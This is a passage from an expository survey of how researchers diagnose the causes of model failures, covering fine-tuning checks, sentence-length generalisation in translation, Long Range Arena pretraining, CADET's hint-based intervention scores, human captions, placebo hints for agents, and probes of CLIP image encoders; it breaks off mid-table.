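With random items, the model gained 10.3 points when the misleading sentence came last and 4.9 points when it could be anywhere, so about half of the improvement seems to depend on position. Chen and Tanrikulu conclude that their selected items remove this dependence, but the model gained 12.4 and 7.0 points with those items, which suggests that much of it remains. They also don't say that they kept the fine-tuning items separate from the test items, so memorised answers may account for some of both gains.

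Accuracy on the original test set can also drop for a mundane reason. In *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021) tested RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on statements about tables from Wikipedia. They edited the statements to switch the correct label between entailment and contradiction, for example by changing an album's length from 46 minutes to 56. RoBERTa labelled 51.5% of the edited statements correctly. Fine-tuning on 100 of them raised this to 57.9% but lowered accuracy on the ordinary test set from 74.9% to 67.4%. Gupta and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa had relied on patterns in the wording of ordinary statements that didn't hold in the edited ones.

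Their figures also fit a simpler explanation, which is that the fine-tuning may just have made the model less likely to answer "neutral". None of the edited statements had that label, which applies to a third of the ordinary ones. On a sample of ordinary statements with the other two labels, accuracy hardly changed (68.9% before and 68.1% after), so most of the loss probably came from neutral statements. Liu and colleagues warn that if one label dominates the fine-tuning items, the model learns to give that label. This explanation does not account for a second experiment, in which Gupta and colleagues edited the tables instead and accuracy on ordinary statements with the other two labels fell from 72.0% to 66.1%.

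### When the model does not adapt

Poor training can easily be mistaken for a limit of the model. Gupta and colleagues trained RoBERTa with three learning rates, which set how far each update moves the weights, and training did not converge with two of them. If they had tried only those two, they could have concluded that RoBERTa couldn't adapt. Learning rates have also misled researchers testing recall in recurrent language models.

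Liu and colleagues tried several learning rates and reported the best, but the spelling and length results still have other possible explanations. Their stopping rule depended on the original data, so fine-tuning could end before the model had learned the new items. Misspellings also differ from word to word, so a thousand examples can cover only some of them, while a handful is enough to learn one fixed phrase. The team did test whether the model failed because it treated each misspelt word as an unfamiliar unit, but a version of ESIM that also processed individual letters showed a similar trend. ESIM's initial gap on the length set was only 2.5 points, which is little evidence of a fundamental weakness.

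A network may fail even with plenty of examples if the training method is wrong for the task. Transformers fail to learn multi-digit multiplication under standard training. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) examined one that had learned it through implicit chain-of-thought, a method that begins with written-out intermediate steps and gradually removes them. That network had learned to combine distant digits as multiplication requires. Some setting of the architecture's weights therefore solves the task, so the difficulty was learnability (whether training finds such a setting) rather than expressivity (whether one exists).

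### Sentence length in translation

Long sentences are an obvious place to look for gaps, because training collections contain few of them. In the English-to-Czech collection that Variš and Bojar used, 30.9 million translations have at most 10 tokens and only 0.4 million have between 71 and 80.

Variš and Bojar began with a task that had no linguistic difficulty. They trained small Transformers to edit strings made up of two different symbols. For each editing operation, they used 28,000 training strings that were 11 to 15 symbols long. The table shows the share of new strings that four of the networks edited perfectly.

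| Operation | 0–10 symbols | 11–15 symbols | 16–20 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the string | 62.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Add a symbol at the end | 59.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Remove the last symbol | 0.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Reverse the string | 0% | 84.4% | 0% |

The failures on short strings are the most informative result. If the networks had too little memory, or could not link distant symbols, short strings should have been easier than the ones in training. A mismatch between the test and training lengths explains the errors on both shorter and longer strings.

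Variš and Bojar trained a separate translation Transformer on each range of Czech sentence lengths. In every test range, the network trained on that range beat the others, which mainly failed by producing output of the wrong length. The network trained on sentences of 71 to 80 tokens wrote translations up to ten times too long for the shortest test sentences. Given a sentence about a company that had closed its headquarters in Žižkov more than six years earlier, the network trained on the shortest sentences left out the place and the date, while the one trained on 51 to 60 tokens translated the whole sentence twice. The longest ranges had much less training data, which probably also lowered the scores of the networks trained on them.

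Variš and Bojar then made artificial long examples by joining short sentence pairs until each example had 51 to 60 tokens. For long test sentences, training on two or three joined sentences worked about as well as training on genuine long ones. This is strong evidence that a lack of long outputs in training causes much of the trouble with long sentences, since words in the joined examples are linked only within each original short sentence. But joining six very short sentences worked less well for test sentences of more than 40 tokens, possibly because training never required the network to link words more than about 10 tokens apart.

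These experiments used Transformers, so the results are only indirect evidence about the recurrent translation networks of 2014. They also don't fully rule out the architecture as a cause, because a different design might handle new lengths after training on the same data. Variš and Bojar think that encoding the distances between words instead of their absolute positions is promising. A follow-up paper, *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (Zavoral, Variš and Bojar, 2024), found that Transformers often generalise to shorter strings but still have serious difficulty with longer ones, although parts of their answers are often correct.

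### The Long Range Arena

The Long Range Arena consists of six classification tasks with inputs of roughly 1,000 to 16,000 elements. They include nested list calculations, film reviews split into single characters, and images turned into one row of pixels. Transformers averaged 53.7% accuracy, while S4, a state space model (a type of recurrent network designed to carry information over long distances), averaged 86.1%. Researchers cited the Transformer's poor results as a main reason to develop new architectures.

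Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023), in *Never Train from Scratch*, pointed out that the networks in these comparisons started from random weights and were trained only to predict the labels. Developers usually pretrain a network first, for example by hiding parts of the input and training it to fill them in. Amos and colleagues added this step using only the inputs in each task's own training set, so the networks received no extra data.

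| Network | Average, labels only | Average, with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, original sizes | 53.7% | 81.8% |
| Transformer, larger, with a newer position encoding | 74.3% | 86.2% |
| S4 | 86.1% | 86.8% |

The larger size and the newer position encoding had reduced the Transformer's deficit from 32 points to 12 before pretraining. With both networks pretrained, the deficit was about half a point.

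Longer training could have produced the same improvement, so Amos and colleagues repeated two tasks with a fixed total number of passes through the data. Using a fifth of those passes for pretraining raised the Transformer's accuracy from 79.1% to 90.2% on film reviews and from 75.0% to 84.5% on images, while S4's accuracy changed by no more than 2 points. In most runs without pretraining, the networks learned their training items almost perfectly but did worse on new ones. Their training data already contained long inputs, so they failed because of what they learned from those inputs when trained only to predict labels.

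Some differences between the architectures remained after pretraining. On raw speech recordings of 16,000 samples, S4 scored 96.5% and the Transformer 91.5%. When each position could use information only from earlier positions, S4 scored 95.1% and the Transformer 86.1%. On images of 65,536 pixels, S4 scored 87.1%, but the Transformer needed too much computation to run.

### Models with unknown training data

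Researchers often don't know what a large language model was trained on, and many models are available only through a company's interface, without access to the weights. One substitute for fine-tuning is to put worked examples in the prompt. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) tested models on school problems with small changes that alter the answer. To address the objection that the models were just unprepared for trick questions, it also tested them with one or five other altered problems and their solutions in the prompt. Scores generally rose, and rose more with five examples, so unfamiliarity explains at least some of the failures. But this check doesn't change the weights, so a model that still fails might succeed after training.

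Researchers who have access to the models' weights can use train-before-test, which means training every model on task-related data before comparing them. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) found that a model's accuracy on MATH500, a mathematics test, varied by over 16% depending on which collection supplied its 1,000 training examples. Their alternative needs only one example with a known answer. It trains the model with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, first on that example and then on the test questions without their answers. In the second stage, an answer earns a reward if it matches the most common answer among the model's own attempts.

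Wang and Heckel applied this procedure to the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math and to versions of it that other teams had trained further for reasoning. Those versions had scored 27 points higher than the base model on average, but the difference almost vanished after the procedure. A version trained on the outputs of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 kept a consistent lead. Wang and Heckel infer that many of the reported gains came from familiarity with the task. Training on half of the questions gave nearly the same accuracy on the other half, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation. However, the procedure also trains the model, so it may have taught the base model some of the reasoning it was only meant to reveal.

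Developers can check their own fine-tuning data for gaps before training. *Diagnosing Capability Gaps in Fine-Tuning Data* (2026), from Microsoft, presents GoalCover, a tool that divides a goal into smaller abilities and estimates how well the data support each one. When the researchers damaged the data for chosen abilities, the scores for those abilities fell by an average of 25.6%, compared with 2.1% for the other abilities. On a financial summarisation task, training on data filtered with the tool raised the average rating of the model's summaries from 3.77 to 4.12 out of 5, and adding artificial examples aimed at the goal raised it to 4.20.

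## Supplying correct intermediate answers to find the failing step

When a model gets a task with several steps wrong, supplying correct intermediate answers can help find the step that failed. To add up the dice in a picture, for example, a model must find the dice, recognise the top face of each, count the spots and add the counts. If the total is wrong, the tester can write the correct spot counts into the prompt and ask again. If the total is then right, the model can add, and the error came from an earlier step. The method needs no access to the weights, so it also works on models available only through a company's interface. Further training can show whether a model can learn the items it fails, but not which step went wrong.

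A tester could instead ask about each step separately, or read the model's written reasoning and look for the first mistake. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (Hu, Potetz and colleagues, 2026) objects that both methods may fail to show what the model relies on when it does the whole task. Even an accurate record would show only that a step and the final answer failed together, not that one failure caused the other.

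### The CADET framework

Hu and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, built CADET, a test set for models that take images and video as well as text. It has ten tasks with 1,144 instances. The team split the tasks into 46 steps and had people write more than 33,000 questions about them. Each question comes with a verified correct answer and a wrong one.

The steps of a task form a dependency graph, in which an arrow runs from step j to step i if solving step i requires the information from step j. In formal terms, the outcome $X_i$ of step i (1 if the model gets it right, 0 if not) is

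$$X_i = f_i(\text{Pa}(X_i), N_i)$$

where $\text{Pa}(X_i)$ is the set of steps with arrows into step i (its prerequisites) and $N_i$ covers everything the graph leaves out, such as randomness in the model's output. In the task Multi-View Sequencing, a model must put several images in order of time. It has to locate objects (step 1), estimate viewpoints (2), compare distances (3), detect motion (4) and decide whether objects are interacting (5). Steps 2 and 3 depend on step 1, step 5 depends on steps 1, 3 and 4, and the final ordering depends on all five.

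The tester can put each prerequisite into one of three states. In state 1 the prompt contains the correct answer, in state 0 it contains a wrong answer, and in state ∅ it contains nothing about that step. A model's capability on step i is its accuracy when all the prerequisites are in the same state a:

$$\text{Cap}(X_i; a) = P(X_i = 1 \mid do(A_{\text{Pa}(X_i)} = a))$$

The *do* means that the tester sets the state instead of observing it. The three states give three measures:

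- Natural capability (NC) is accuracy with no help.
- Intrinsic capability (IC) is accuracy with correct answers to all prerequisites.
- Resilience capability (RC) is accuracy with wrong answers to all prerequisites.

If IC is much higher than NC, the model can do the step but usually makes a mistake before reaching it. If IC is also low, the model has trouble with the step itself, or with something missing from the graph.

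### Scoring the influence of one step

To find out which prerequisite matters most, Hu and colleagues change one at a time. Let $P(u, v)$ be the accuracy of the final answer when prerequisite i is in state u and all the others are in state v. For a pair of states a and a′, the necessity score N and the sufficiency score S are

$$N_{(a,a')} = \max\left\{0, \frac{P(a,a) - P(a',a)}{P(a,a)}\right\}, \qquad S_{(a,a')} = \max\left\{0, \frac{P(a,a') - P(a',a')}{1 - P(a',a')}\right\}$$

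The most useful pair is a = 1 and a′ = ∅. N is then the share of successes that become failures when the prompt contains every correct answer except the one for step i. S is the share of failures that become successes when the prompt contains the correct answer for step i and no others.

In the paper's example, Multi-View Sequencing, final accuracy was 0.27 without help and 0.65 when the prompt supplied only the viewpoints. The gain is 0.38 and the failures without help were 0.73, so

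$$S = \frac{0.65 - 0.27}{1 - 0.27} = \frac{0.38}{0.73} \approx 0.52$$

Supplying the correct viewpoints fixes about 52% of the failures. When separate questions tested each step, the model was least accurate on step 5, so a tester who chose the step with the lowest accuracy would have picked the wrong one.

The 52% is a lower bound, because a hint can also turn right answers into wrong ones. The difference of 0.38 is the share of items the hint fixes minus the share it breaks. If it breaks none, it fixes 38 in every 100 items. If it breaks 5, it must fix 43, or 59% of the failures. N is a lower bound for the same reason.

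The scores also don't show each step's share of the failures. In a task that involves counting musical notes, three prerequisites each have an S between 0.51 and 0.59, for a total above 1.5, because supplying any one of them repairs many of the same failures. Their N is only 0.04 to 0.16, so leaving one out does little harm when the prompt supplies the rest. Supplying a wrong answer for one does far more harm, turning between 27% and 73% of the successes into failures when the other answers are correct.

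With five prerequisites, trying every combination of states would take 243 runs per item. CADET varies one prerequisite at a time and keeps the others in a common state, so it needs 33 runs, or 12 if it uses only the states 1 and ∅.

### Results on twelve models

Hu and colleagues tested twelve models from the Gemini, GPT, Grok, Gemma, Qwen and Kimi families. The table shows average accuracy on the 30 steps that have prerequisites. In "cognitive" steps, the model uses facts it has already extracted, for instance to explain causes or to count.

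| Kind of step | No help (NC) | Correct prerequisites (IC) | Wrong prerequisites (RC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Spatial | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Temporal | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Cognitive | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.45 |

Without help, the models did worst on cognitive steps. Giving them correct answers to the prerequisite steps removed 54% of their errors on cognitive steps, compared with about a quarter on spatial and temporal steps. This suggests that many of the cognitive errors came from earlier mistakes rather than poor reasoning. The correct answers also nearly closed some gaps between models. On cognitive steps, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.59 to 0.84, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 0.48 to 0.84.

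The high IC on cognitive steps depends partly on how much work remains after the hints. In the dice task, the prompt already contains the number of spots on each die, so the model only has to add a few small numbers, which is much easier than working out a direction from several camera views. The result shows that these particular cognitive steps were rarely the obstacle, but it is weaker evidence that models are better at reasoning than at handling space.

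Supplying the most influential prerequisite gave 84% of the improvement from supplying all of them. It was rarely the one on which the models scored lowest. In tasks with many prerequisites (5.25 on average), supplying the most influential one gave 76% of the full improvement, while supplying the lowest-scoring one gave 36%. Hu and colleagues chose the most influential prerequisite by its effect, so no other could have done better, but the size of the gap shows that a low score on a step is a poor guide to which step most limits accuracy on the final answer. The most influential prerequisites were largely the same across models.

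### What else a hint can change

A hint may give away the answer to the step under test. In CADET's maze task, the model must identify which of several candidates is the exit at every point along the route. The answer is always the same, so supplying it for an earlier point would reveal it for the current one. Hu and colleagues therefore left those answers out and drew the correct path so far on the image instead. Accuracy then stayed flat until one step before the exit.

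Ten of the twelve models did better on cognitive steps when given wrong answers to the prerequisite steps than when given no hints. The hints may help partly because each includes the step's question, which gives the model an outline to follow. Hu and colleagues checked this on two models by supplying the questions without answers. Average accuracy rose from 0.53 to 0.58, compared with 0.71 when the prompt also contained the correct answers, so the questions alone produced more than a quarter of the gain. The wrong answers may also have been informative, because the team chose numbers close to the right ones, for example within 2 of a true value of 5.

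The effect was largest in a task where the model repeatedly works out a position and chooses the next action. After about 14 steps, supplying wrong answers to all the earlier steps improved the choice of action about as much as supplying correct ones. A tester who had supplied only correct answers would have wrongly credited the gain to their correctness.

The graph is the experimenters' assumption, and Hu and colleagues don't claim that their graphs are complete. A missing prerequisite doesn't change the measured effects, which come from running the model with and without each hint, but it can lead the tester to misinterpret them. The model's errors on that prerequisite remain when the prompt supplies all the others, and the tester will blame those errors on the step itself.

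The model also may not follow the graph. A prerequisite can have low scores because the model already gets it right, because the other hints make up for it, or because the model reaches the answer by another route. The scores alone can't distinguish these cases. A high score shows that the information helps when it is in the prompt, but not that the model normally computes it on the way to an answer.

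### Two hints, separately and together

Xu, Li and Ma (2026), in *What Breaks in Multi-Image Schema Application?*, combined this method with a factorial design like the one Sarkar used for drawings. Each of their 72 items has 16 images. One image is a codebook that assigns made-up codes to colours and head shapes, and another shows two characters holding objects. The model must find the two characters, look up their colours and head shapes, and give their code names in the right order. Xu and colleagues supplied text versions of the codebook, the characters' appearances, both, or neither. The average scores of three models were as follows.

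| | Appearances not supplied | Appearances supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Codebook not supplied | 42.6% | 97.2% |
| Codebook supplied | 36.6% | 100% |

Giving the models the correct appearances raised accuracy by 54.6 points, so they could nearly always read the codebook image and combine the codes once they knew what to look up. This agrees with a separate test in which Xu and colleagues asked only for the appearances, and the models got both right 49.1% of the time.

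Supplying the codebook alone lowered scores by 6 points, mostly because more answers were in the wrong format. Claude Sonnet 5 ended its answer with the required line 88.9% of the time without hints and 50.0% of the time with the codebook. When Xu and colleagues scored answers regardless of format, the codebook made almost no difference (+0.5 points).

Xu and colleagues also counted changes item by item, which shows how close the sufficiency score S comes to the true share of failures fixed. Supplying the appearances fixed 119 of the 124 failures (96.0%) and broke one correct answer. S uses only the net change of 118, so it gives 95.2%.

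Their diagnosis is still coarse, because the hint replaces several operations at once: finding the objects, picking out the characters, recognising two attributes for each and keeping the order. The models also may not always depend on the step as defined. When a model failed the separate question about appearances, it still gave the right code names 23.6% of the time. It may have read the image correctly on only one of the two attempts, or it may handle the full task differently.

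### Perception and reasoning in visual puzzles

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles with coloured grids. A solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after some change, infers the rule and applies it to a new grid. People find the puzzles fairly easy, and researchers have often taken AI models' poor scores as evidence that the models cannot reason. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposed that the models fail mainly because they misread the images.

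To test this, the study added a stage before the reasoning in which a model described each image in words. A model then solved the puzzle using both the descriptions and the images. Each image was described separately, so no description could leak a rule that links several images. The study used three sets of ARC-style puzzles and two models from 2023 and 2024.

| Puzzles | Model | Images only | With the model's own descriptions |
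|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC (small grids) | GPT-4o | 8.1% | 20.1% |
| Bongard-LOGO (sorting drawings by a shared concept) | GPT-4o | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| ACRE (which objects make a board light up) | LLaVA-1.5 | 22.0% | 34.5% |

On ACRE, Wang and colleagues then had the stronger GPT-4o write the descriptions while LLaVA-1.5 still solved the puzzles. Accuracy rose to 82.5%, compared with 93.0% for GPT-4o alone. Better descriptions removed more than three quarters of LLaVA-1.5's original failures, which is strong evidence that it could do most of the reasoning. The result doesn't show whether LLaVA-1.5's own image representations lack the details or whether it fails to use them. Probes, which are small models trained to read a chosen feature from a network's representations, could help answer that.

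The study's figure that about 80% of failures come from perception has a weaker basis. Wang and colleagues read the models' written reasoning and assigned each failure to the earliest mistake. Perception comes before reasoning, so a solution with both kinds of mistake counts as a perception failure. Once the models had descriptions, reasoning failures rose from 5 to 13 in the Mini-ARC sample and from 6 to 14 in the Bongard-LOGO sample. This suggests that in some of the original perception failures, the model would probably have reasoned incorrectly even if it had perceived the problem correctly.

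On Mini-ARC, 39 of 44 failures were attributed to perception after the solutions were read, but adding descriptions removed only about 13% of failures. GPT-4o's own descriptions still contained many errors, so this doesn't refute the diagnosis, but nobody has yet confirmed it for Mini-ARC with reliable descriptions. Wang and colleagues attribute the gains from a model's own descriptions solely to better perception. But writing a description also gives the model more computation before it answers, and they did not test whether irrelevant text of the same length would help as much.

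### Captions written by people

A description written by a person and checked for accuracy avoids the errors a model might make in describing the image. *DISSECT* (2026), a test on chemistry and biology, supplies an expert's annotation along with the image. In *Lost in Perception*, Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues (2026) gave five models physics and geometry problems with either the original diagram or, in its place, a caption written by the model itself or by a person. The table shows average accuracy.

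| Test set | Diagram | Model's own caption | Human caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysReason (physics) | 28.7% | 34.0% | 39.0% |
| PhysUniBench (physics) | 35.4% | 38.6% | 37.4% |
| SeePhys (physics) | 26.9% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Geometry3K (school geometry) | 46.9% | 42.1% | 73.2% |
| OlympiadBench (competition geometry) | 32.1% | 33.9% | 32.4% |

Misread diagrams seem to cause a large share of the failures on Geometry3K and very few on OlympiadBench, although both test geometry. A tester who used only one benchmark would draw a conclusion about geometry that does not hold for the other.

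Jaiswal and colleagues also took the problems each model failed with the diagram and calculated its recovery rate, the share it solved with the human caption. In physics, Gemini 2.5 Flash recovered 61%, while the other four models recovered between 7% and 19%. In geometry, the rates ran from 33% to 58%. The researchers interpreted a high rate as a sign that perception was blocking the model and a low rate as a sign of poor reasoning.

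A recovery rate counts only answers that go from wrong to right, and the model might have corrected some of those on a second attempt with the same diagram. The study's figures suggest how much answers can change between conditions. Adding the diagram to the question made Qwen2.5-VL 72B fail 46.1% of the PhysUniBench problems it had solved from the text alone, but its overall score rose from 28.8% to 32.2%. For every 100 problems, it must have lost about 13 and gained about 17. Recovery rates of 7% to 19% are hard to interpret without repeated runs under identical conditions, which would show how much of this change is due to chance.

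A caption can also contain part of the reasoning. Jaiswal and colleagues asked the models to include the "governing principles" in their captions, and choosing the right principle is often much of the work in solving a physics or geometry problem. This may be why Gemini 2.5 Flash did better in geometry with its own captions (71.4%) than with human captions (67.0%), even though an automated judge found errors in at least 70% of its captions.

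### Removing the scaffolding in stages

Another way to locate a failure is to supply nearly all the intermediate work in the prompt, then remove it piece by piece. Liu, Fu and Wu (2026) did this in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, using 2,417 questions that require combining two to four facts. Nine language models had to produce the reasoning graph themselves, with a sub-question, an answer and supporting paragraphs at each step, and arrows between the steps.

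| Setting | In the prompt | The model must produce | Most common error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | sub-questions, their answers, paragraphs | arrows | missing or shortcut arrows (all nine models) |
| B | sub-questions, paragraphs | answers, evidence, arrows | wrong answer with wrong evidence (eight of nine) |
| C | original question, paragraphs | the whole graph | too few steps, or steps wrongly connected (eight of nine) |

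The most common error thus moves from the arrows to the individual answers and then to the division into steps. Part of this shift is built in, since a model in setting A can only get arrows wrong, so the size of the errors is more informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.994 out of 1 for matching the correct arrows in setting A, but 0.697 for its answers in setting B. Models also ranked differently on the two abilities. Qwen3-32B beat Llama-3.1-70B on arrows in setting A (0.985 to 0.899) but lost to it on answers in setting B (0.419 to 0.625).

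Some of these differences may come from the format. Qwen3-8B scored 0.809 on arrows in setting A and 0.970 in setting B, where it had less help. Liu, Fu and Wu traced the lower score to the example in the setting A prompt, which the model had copied too closely. A different prompt raised the score to about 0.92. They also note that a question may have several valid reasoning graphs, so a model can lose marks for dividing the reasoning into sound steps that differ from the reference.

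A further experiment shows that a model may ignore a hint. On 446 questions where Llama-3.1-70B had drawn some arrows wrongly, its final answers scored 0.620 with its own arrows in the prompt and 0.622 with the correct ones. That comparison alone would suggest that the arrows don't matter. But when the arrows determined which earlier answers the model saw at each step, it scored 0.599 with its own arrows and 0.657 with the correct ones.

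A hint that works is not yet a repair, because the tester takes it from an answer key that the model doesn't have in normal use. In *Diagnosis is not a policy* (2026), supplying one more correct intermediate result raised accuracy by as much as 43 points, but the practical corrections did not raise it as much. One targeted correction, tried on 104 cases, fixed five and broke two.

### Placebo hints and newer models

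AI agents take many actions in sequence, and each result affects the later ones. A tester who edits the record of a finished run can't tell whether the agent would have recovered from the change. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) therefore replaces an intermediate result during the run and lets the agent continue.

Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Success*, added a control for the effect of the interruption itself. They suspected that one obstacle kept Gemini 2.5 Flash from reaching a checkpoint that it had to pass before it could use the ability under test. In some runs, they gave the agent a hint about the obstacle. They paired each of these with a run with the same setup, in which the agent instead received a placebo, a message of the same length, sent at the same moment, with no useful information. They fixed the messages, the order of the runs and the main statistical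 test before they started.

Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the checkpoint in 95.4% of the 87 runs with the hint and 65.5% of the paired runs with the placebo. The outcomes differed in 32 pairs, and the run with the hint did better in 29 of them. If the hint had no effect, each of these pairs would be equally likely to favor the hint or the placebo, and a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 400,000 experiments. After reaching the checkpoint, the agent completed the task 97.6% of the time. The obstacle was therefore a cause of the agent's failures, while the ability under test rarely caused any.

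Shao and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a newer model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and changed nothing else.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the checkpoint with the hint | 95.4% | 79.1% |
| Reached the checkpoint with the placebo | 65.5% | 98.9% |
| Completed the task after reaching it | 97.6% | 36.1% |

The newer model almost always reached the checkpoint without the hint, so the hint had little to fix, and adding it made the model miss the checkpoint in about a fifth of runs. Shao and colleagues don't know why the hint hurt or what caused the later failures. The old diagnosis was correct for the older model, but anyone who applied it to the newer one would have worked on an obstacle that no longer mattered and overlooked the stage where most failures now occurred.

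## Whether the information is lost or merely unused: vision-language models

Better descriptions of the images fixed most of LLaVA-1.5's failures on the ACRE puzzles, but didn't show whether its image representations had lost the details or the model hadn't used them. Developers need a better image encoder if the details were lost, but a better encoder may change little if the model didn't use them.

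LLaVA-1.5 has the three-part design common among vision-language models. An image encoder cuts the picture into small squares, called patches, and produces a vector for each. In LLaVA-1.5, the encoder comes from CLIP and produces 576 patch vectors of 1,024 numbers each. A connector, which in LLaVA-1.5 is a two-layer network, converts them to the format of the language model's word vectors. The language model receives the converted vectors along with the question and writes the answer. If it answers that a dog facing left is facing right, the error could come from any of the three parts.

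CLIP itself uses the encoder differently. The encoder also produces one summary vector for the whole image, and CLIP compares only this vector with the vector of a caption. The score is their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

### Different images with similar CLIP vectors

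Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, blamed the encoder. They reasoned that if two visibly different images have nearly the same CLIP vector, the encoder must have recorded at least one of them ambiguously. They automatically searched two large image collections for pairs with a similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an image network trained without text. They called these CLIP-blind pairs.

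For 150 of these pairs, the team found a detail that differed between the two images and wrote a simple question about it for each image, such as "Is the dog facing left or right?" These questions make up the MMVP test. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly, so guessing would score 25%. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. Of the models tested, only GPT-4V and Gemini scored above 25% on pairs.

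Tong and colleagues then sorted the questions into nine visual patterns, including orientation, counting and viewpoint, and built a second test that can be run directly on CLIP networks. Larger CLIP networks with more training data improved on only two of the nine patterns. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which both use CLIP's encoder, tended to do badly on the same patterns as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. This is limited evidence that the encoder causes their failures, because with only nine patterns a correlation of 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.93, and some patterns may be harder for any system.

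Changing the encoder gave more direct evidence. When the team blended DINOv2's vectors into CLIP's, accuracy on MMVP rose until DINOv2 supplied about three quarters of the mixture, but the model got worse at following instructions. Alternating vectors from the two encoders improved accuracy without weakening instruction following. The encoder's output therefore affects these failures. But DINOv2's vectors could help either by adding details missing from CLIP's or by presenting the same details in a form that the language model learns to use more easily.

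### Why high similarity does not prove a loss

Suppose a vector has two numbers. The first represents everything that two photographs of a dog have in common, and the second represents the direction the dog is facing. Let the vectors be $u = (1, 0.1)$ and $v = (1, -0.1)$. Then

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{1 - 0.01}{1 + 0.01} \approx 0.98$$

This pair would pass the 0.95 threshold, yet the sign of the second number gives the dog's direction without error. A later layer could drop the first number and multiply the second by ten. The direction would be lost if both photographs had the same vector. It would also be hard to recover if the second number varied as much for other reasons, such as lighting. Cosine similarity measures how large the difference is relative to the whole vector, but not whether a later layer can extract it.

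*Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) makes the related point that two images with opposite labels can have so much else in common that a high similarity between them is justified. The same objection applies to *Difficult Task Yes but Simple Task No* (2024), which built another test from image pairs with similarities between 0.96 and 0.99 and inferred that CLIP had left out or incorrectly encoded some feature of at least one image.

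### The same encoder with a different reader

The most direct reply came from Li, Koh and Du (2024) in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, first titled *On Erroneous Agreements of CLIP Image Embeddings*. They compared CLIP with LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP's image encoder with its weights unchanged. LLaVA-1.5's language model receives information about an image only through that encoder, so if LLaVA-1.5 can tell two images apart, the encoder has preserved the difference between them.

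Their main test was What'sUp, a set of photographs by Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) in which the same two objects appear in different positions, such as a mug to the left or right of a plate. The CLIP vectors for the left and right versions have an average similarity above 0.99. The table shows the share of pairs in which a model matched both images to the correct captions. Chance is 25%.

| Test | CLIP | LLaVA-1.5 |
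|---|---|---|
| What'sUp, left or right | 1.9% | 93.2% |
| What'sUp, on or under | 23.3% | 52.4% |
| Winoground | 27.8% | 39.8% |
| MMVP, adapted to caption matching | 14.0% | 36.0% |

CLIP scores far below chance at telling left from right because it usually picks the same caption for both images. LLaVA-1.5 scores 93.2%, which shows that the encoder's output contains the difference between the images.

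The result on MMVP is less decisive. LLaVA-1.5 did better than chance on image pairs that Tong and colleagues had selected for their similar CLIP vectors, so high similarity doesn't always mean that the encoder lost the details that distinguish the images. But the model failed on 64% of the pairs, and its successes on the rest don't show whether the encoder had lost those details in the pairs it failed.

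Li and colleagues then investigated why CLIP does so much worse with the same encoder. Training CLIP further on LLaVA-1.5's data left it at chance, even when they added wrong captions that swapped "left" and "right". A stronger text encoder did not solve the problem either. The choice of vectors had the largest effect. A version of LLaVA-1.5 trained on only the summary vector matched 8.7% of the left-right pairs correctly, compared with 68.9% for a version trained the same way on all the patch vectors.

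So the two diagnoses partly concern different vectors. Tong and colleagues measured the similarity of summary vectors, and in this experiment a language model could not tell left from right using the summary vector either. The patch vectors, which LLaVA-1.5 normally uses, still contained the difference.

Including the question in the prompt also matters. Li and colleagues converted LLaVA-1.5 into a network that produces a single vector for an image, and compared that vector with caption vectors by cosine similarity, as CLIP does. The network matched 95.1% of the left-right pairs when the prompt included the question about the objects' positions, and none when it did not. The researchers conclude that the question helps the language model select the relevant details from the patches. Without the question, the vector has to hold the details needed to answer any question about the image.

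The wording of a question can also make a model appear to lack visual information that it has. On photographs of one object in front of or behind another, LLaVA-1.5 got 52.9% of pairs right when Li and colleagues asked whether the image showed a given caption, and 97.1% when they asked "front or behind". The encoder's output was the same for both questions. They chose wordings that worked well, which is reasonable for showing that the information is present but overstates how reliably the model uses it.

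### BlindTest and linear probes

Another way to look for information in a representation is to train a probe on it. A linear probe for a yes-or-no question multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. The network's own weights stay fixed. If the probe is accurate on images it was not trained on, the vector must contain information about the answer.

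*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) combined probes with BlindTest, seven tasks with simple drawings. The tasks include counting the points where two lines cross, deciding whether two circles overlap, and naming the circled letter in a word. Four leading models of the time averaged 58.07%, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 77.84%. The team expected people to score 100%.

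The team at first suspected that an encoder fails to record such details because it processes the image before the model has read the question. To check this, they trained linear probes on averaged patch vectors from two small open-weight models. They used 8,880 images for the two-circle task and 4,410 for the line task, then tested the probes on new images. Chance accuracy is 50% for circles and 33.3% for lines.

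| Model and encoder | Task | Probe before the connector | Probe after the connector | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
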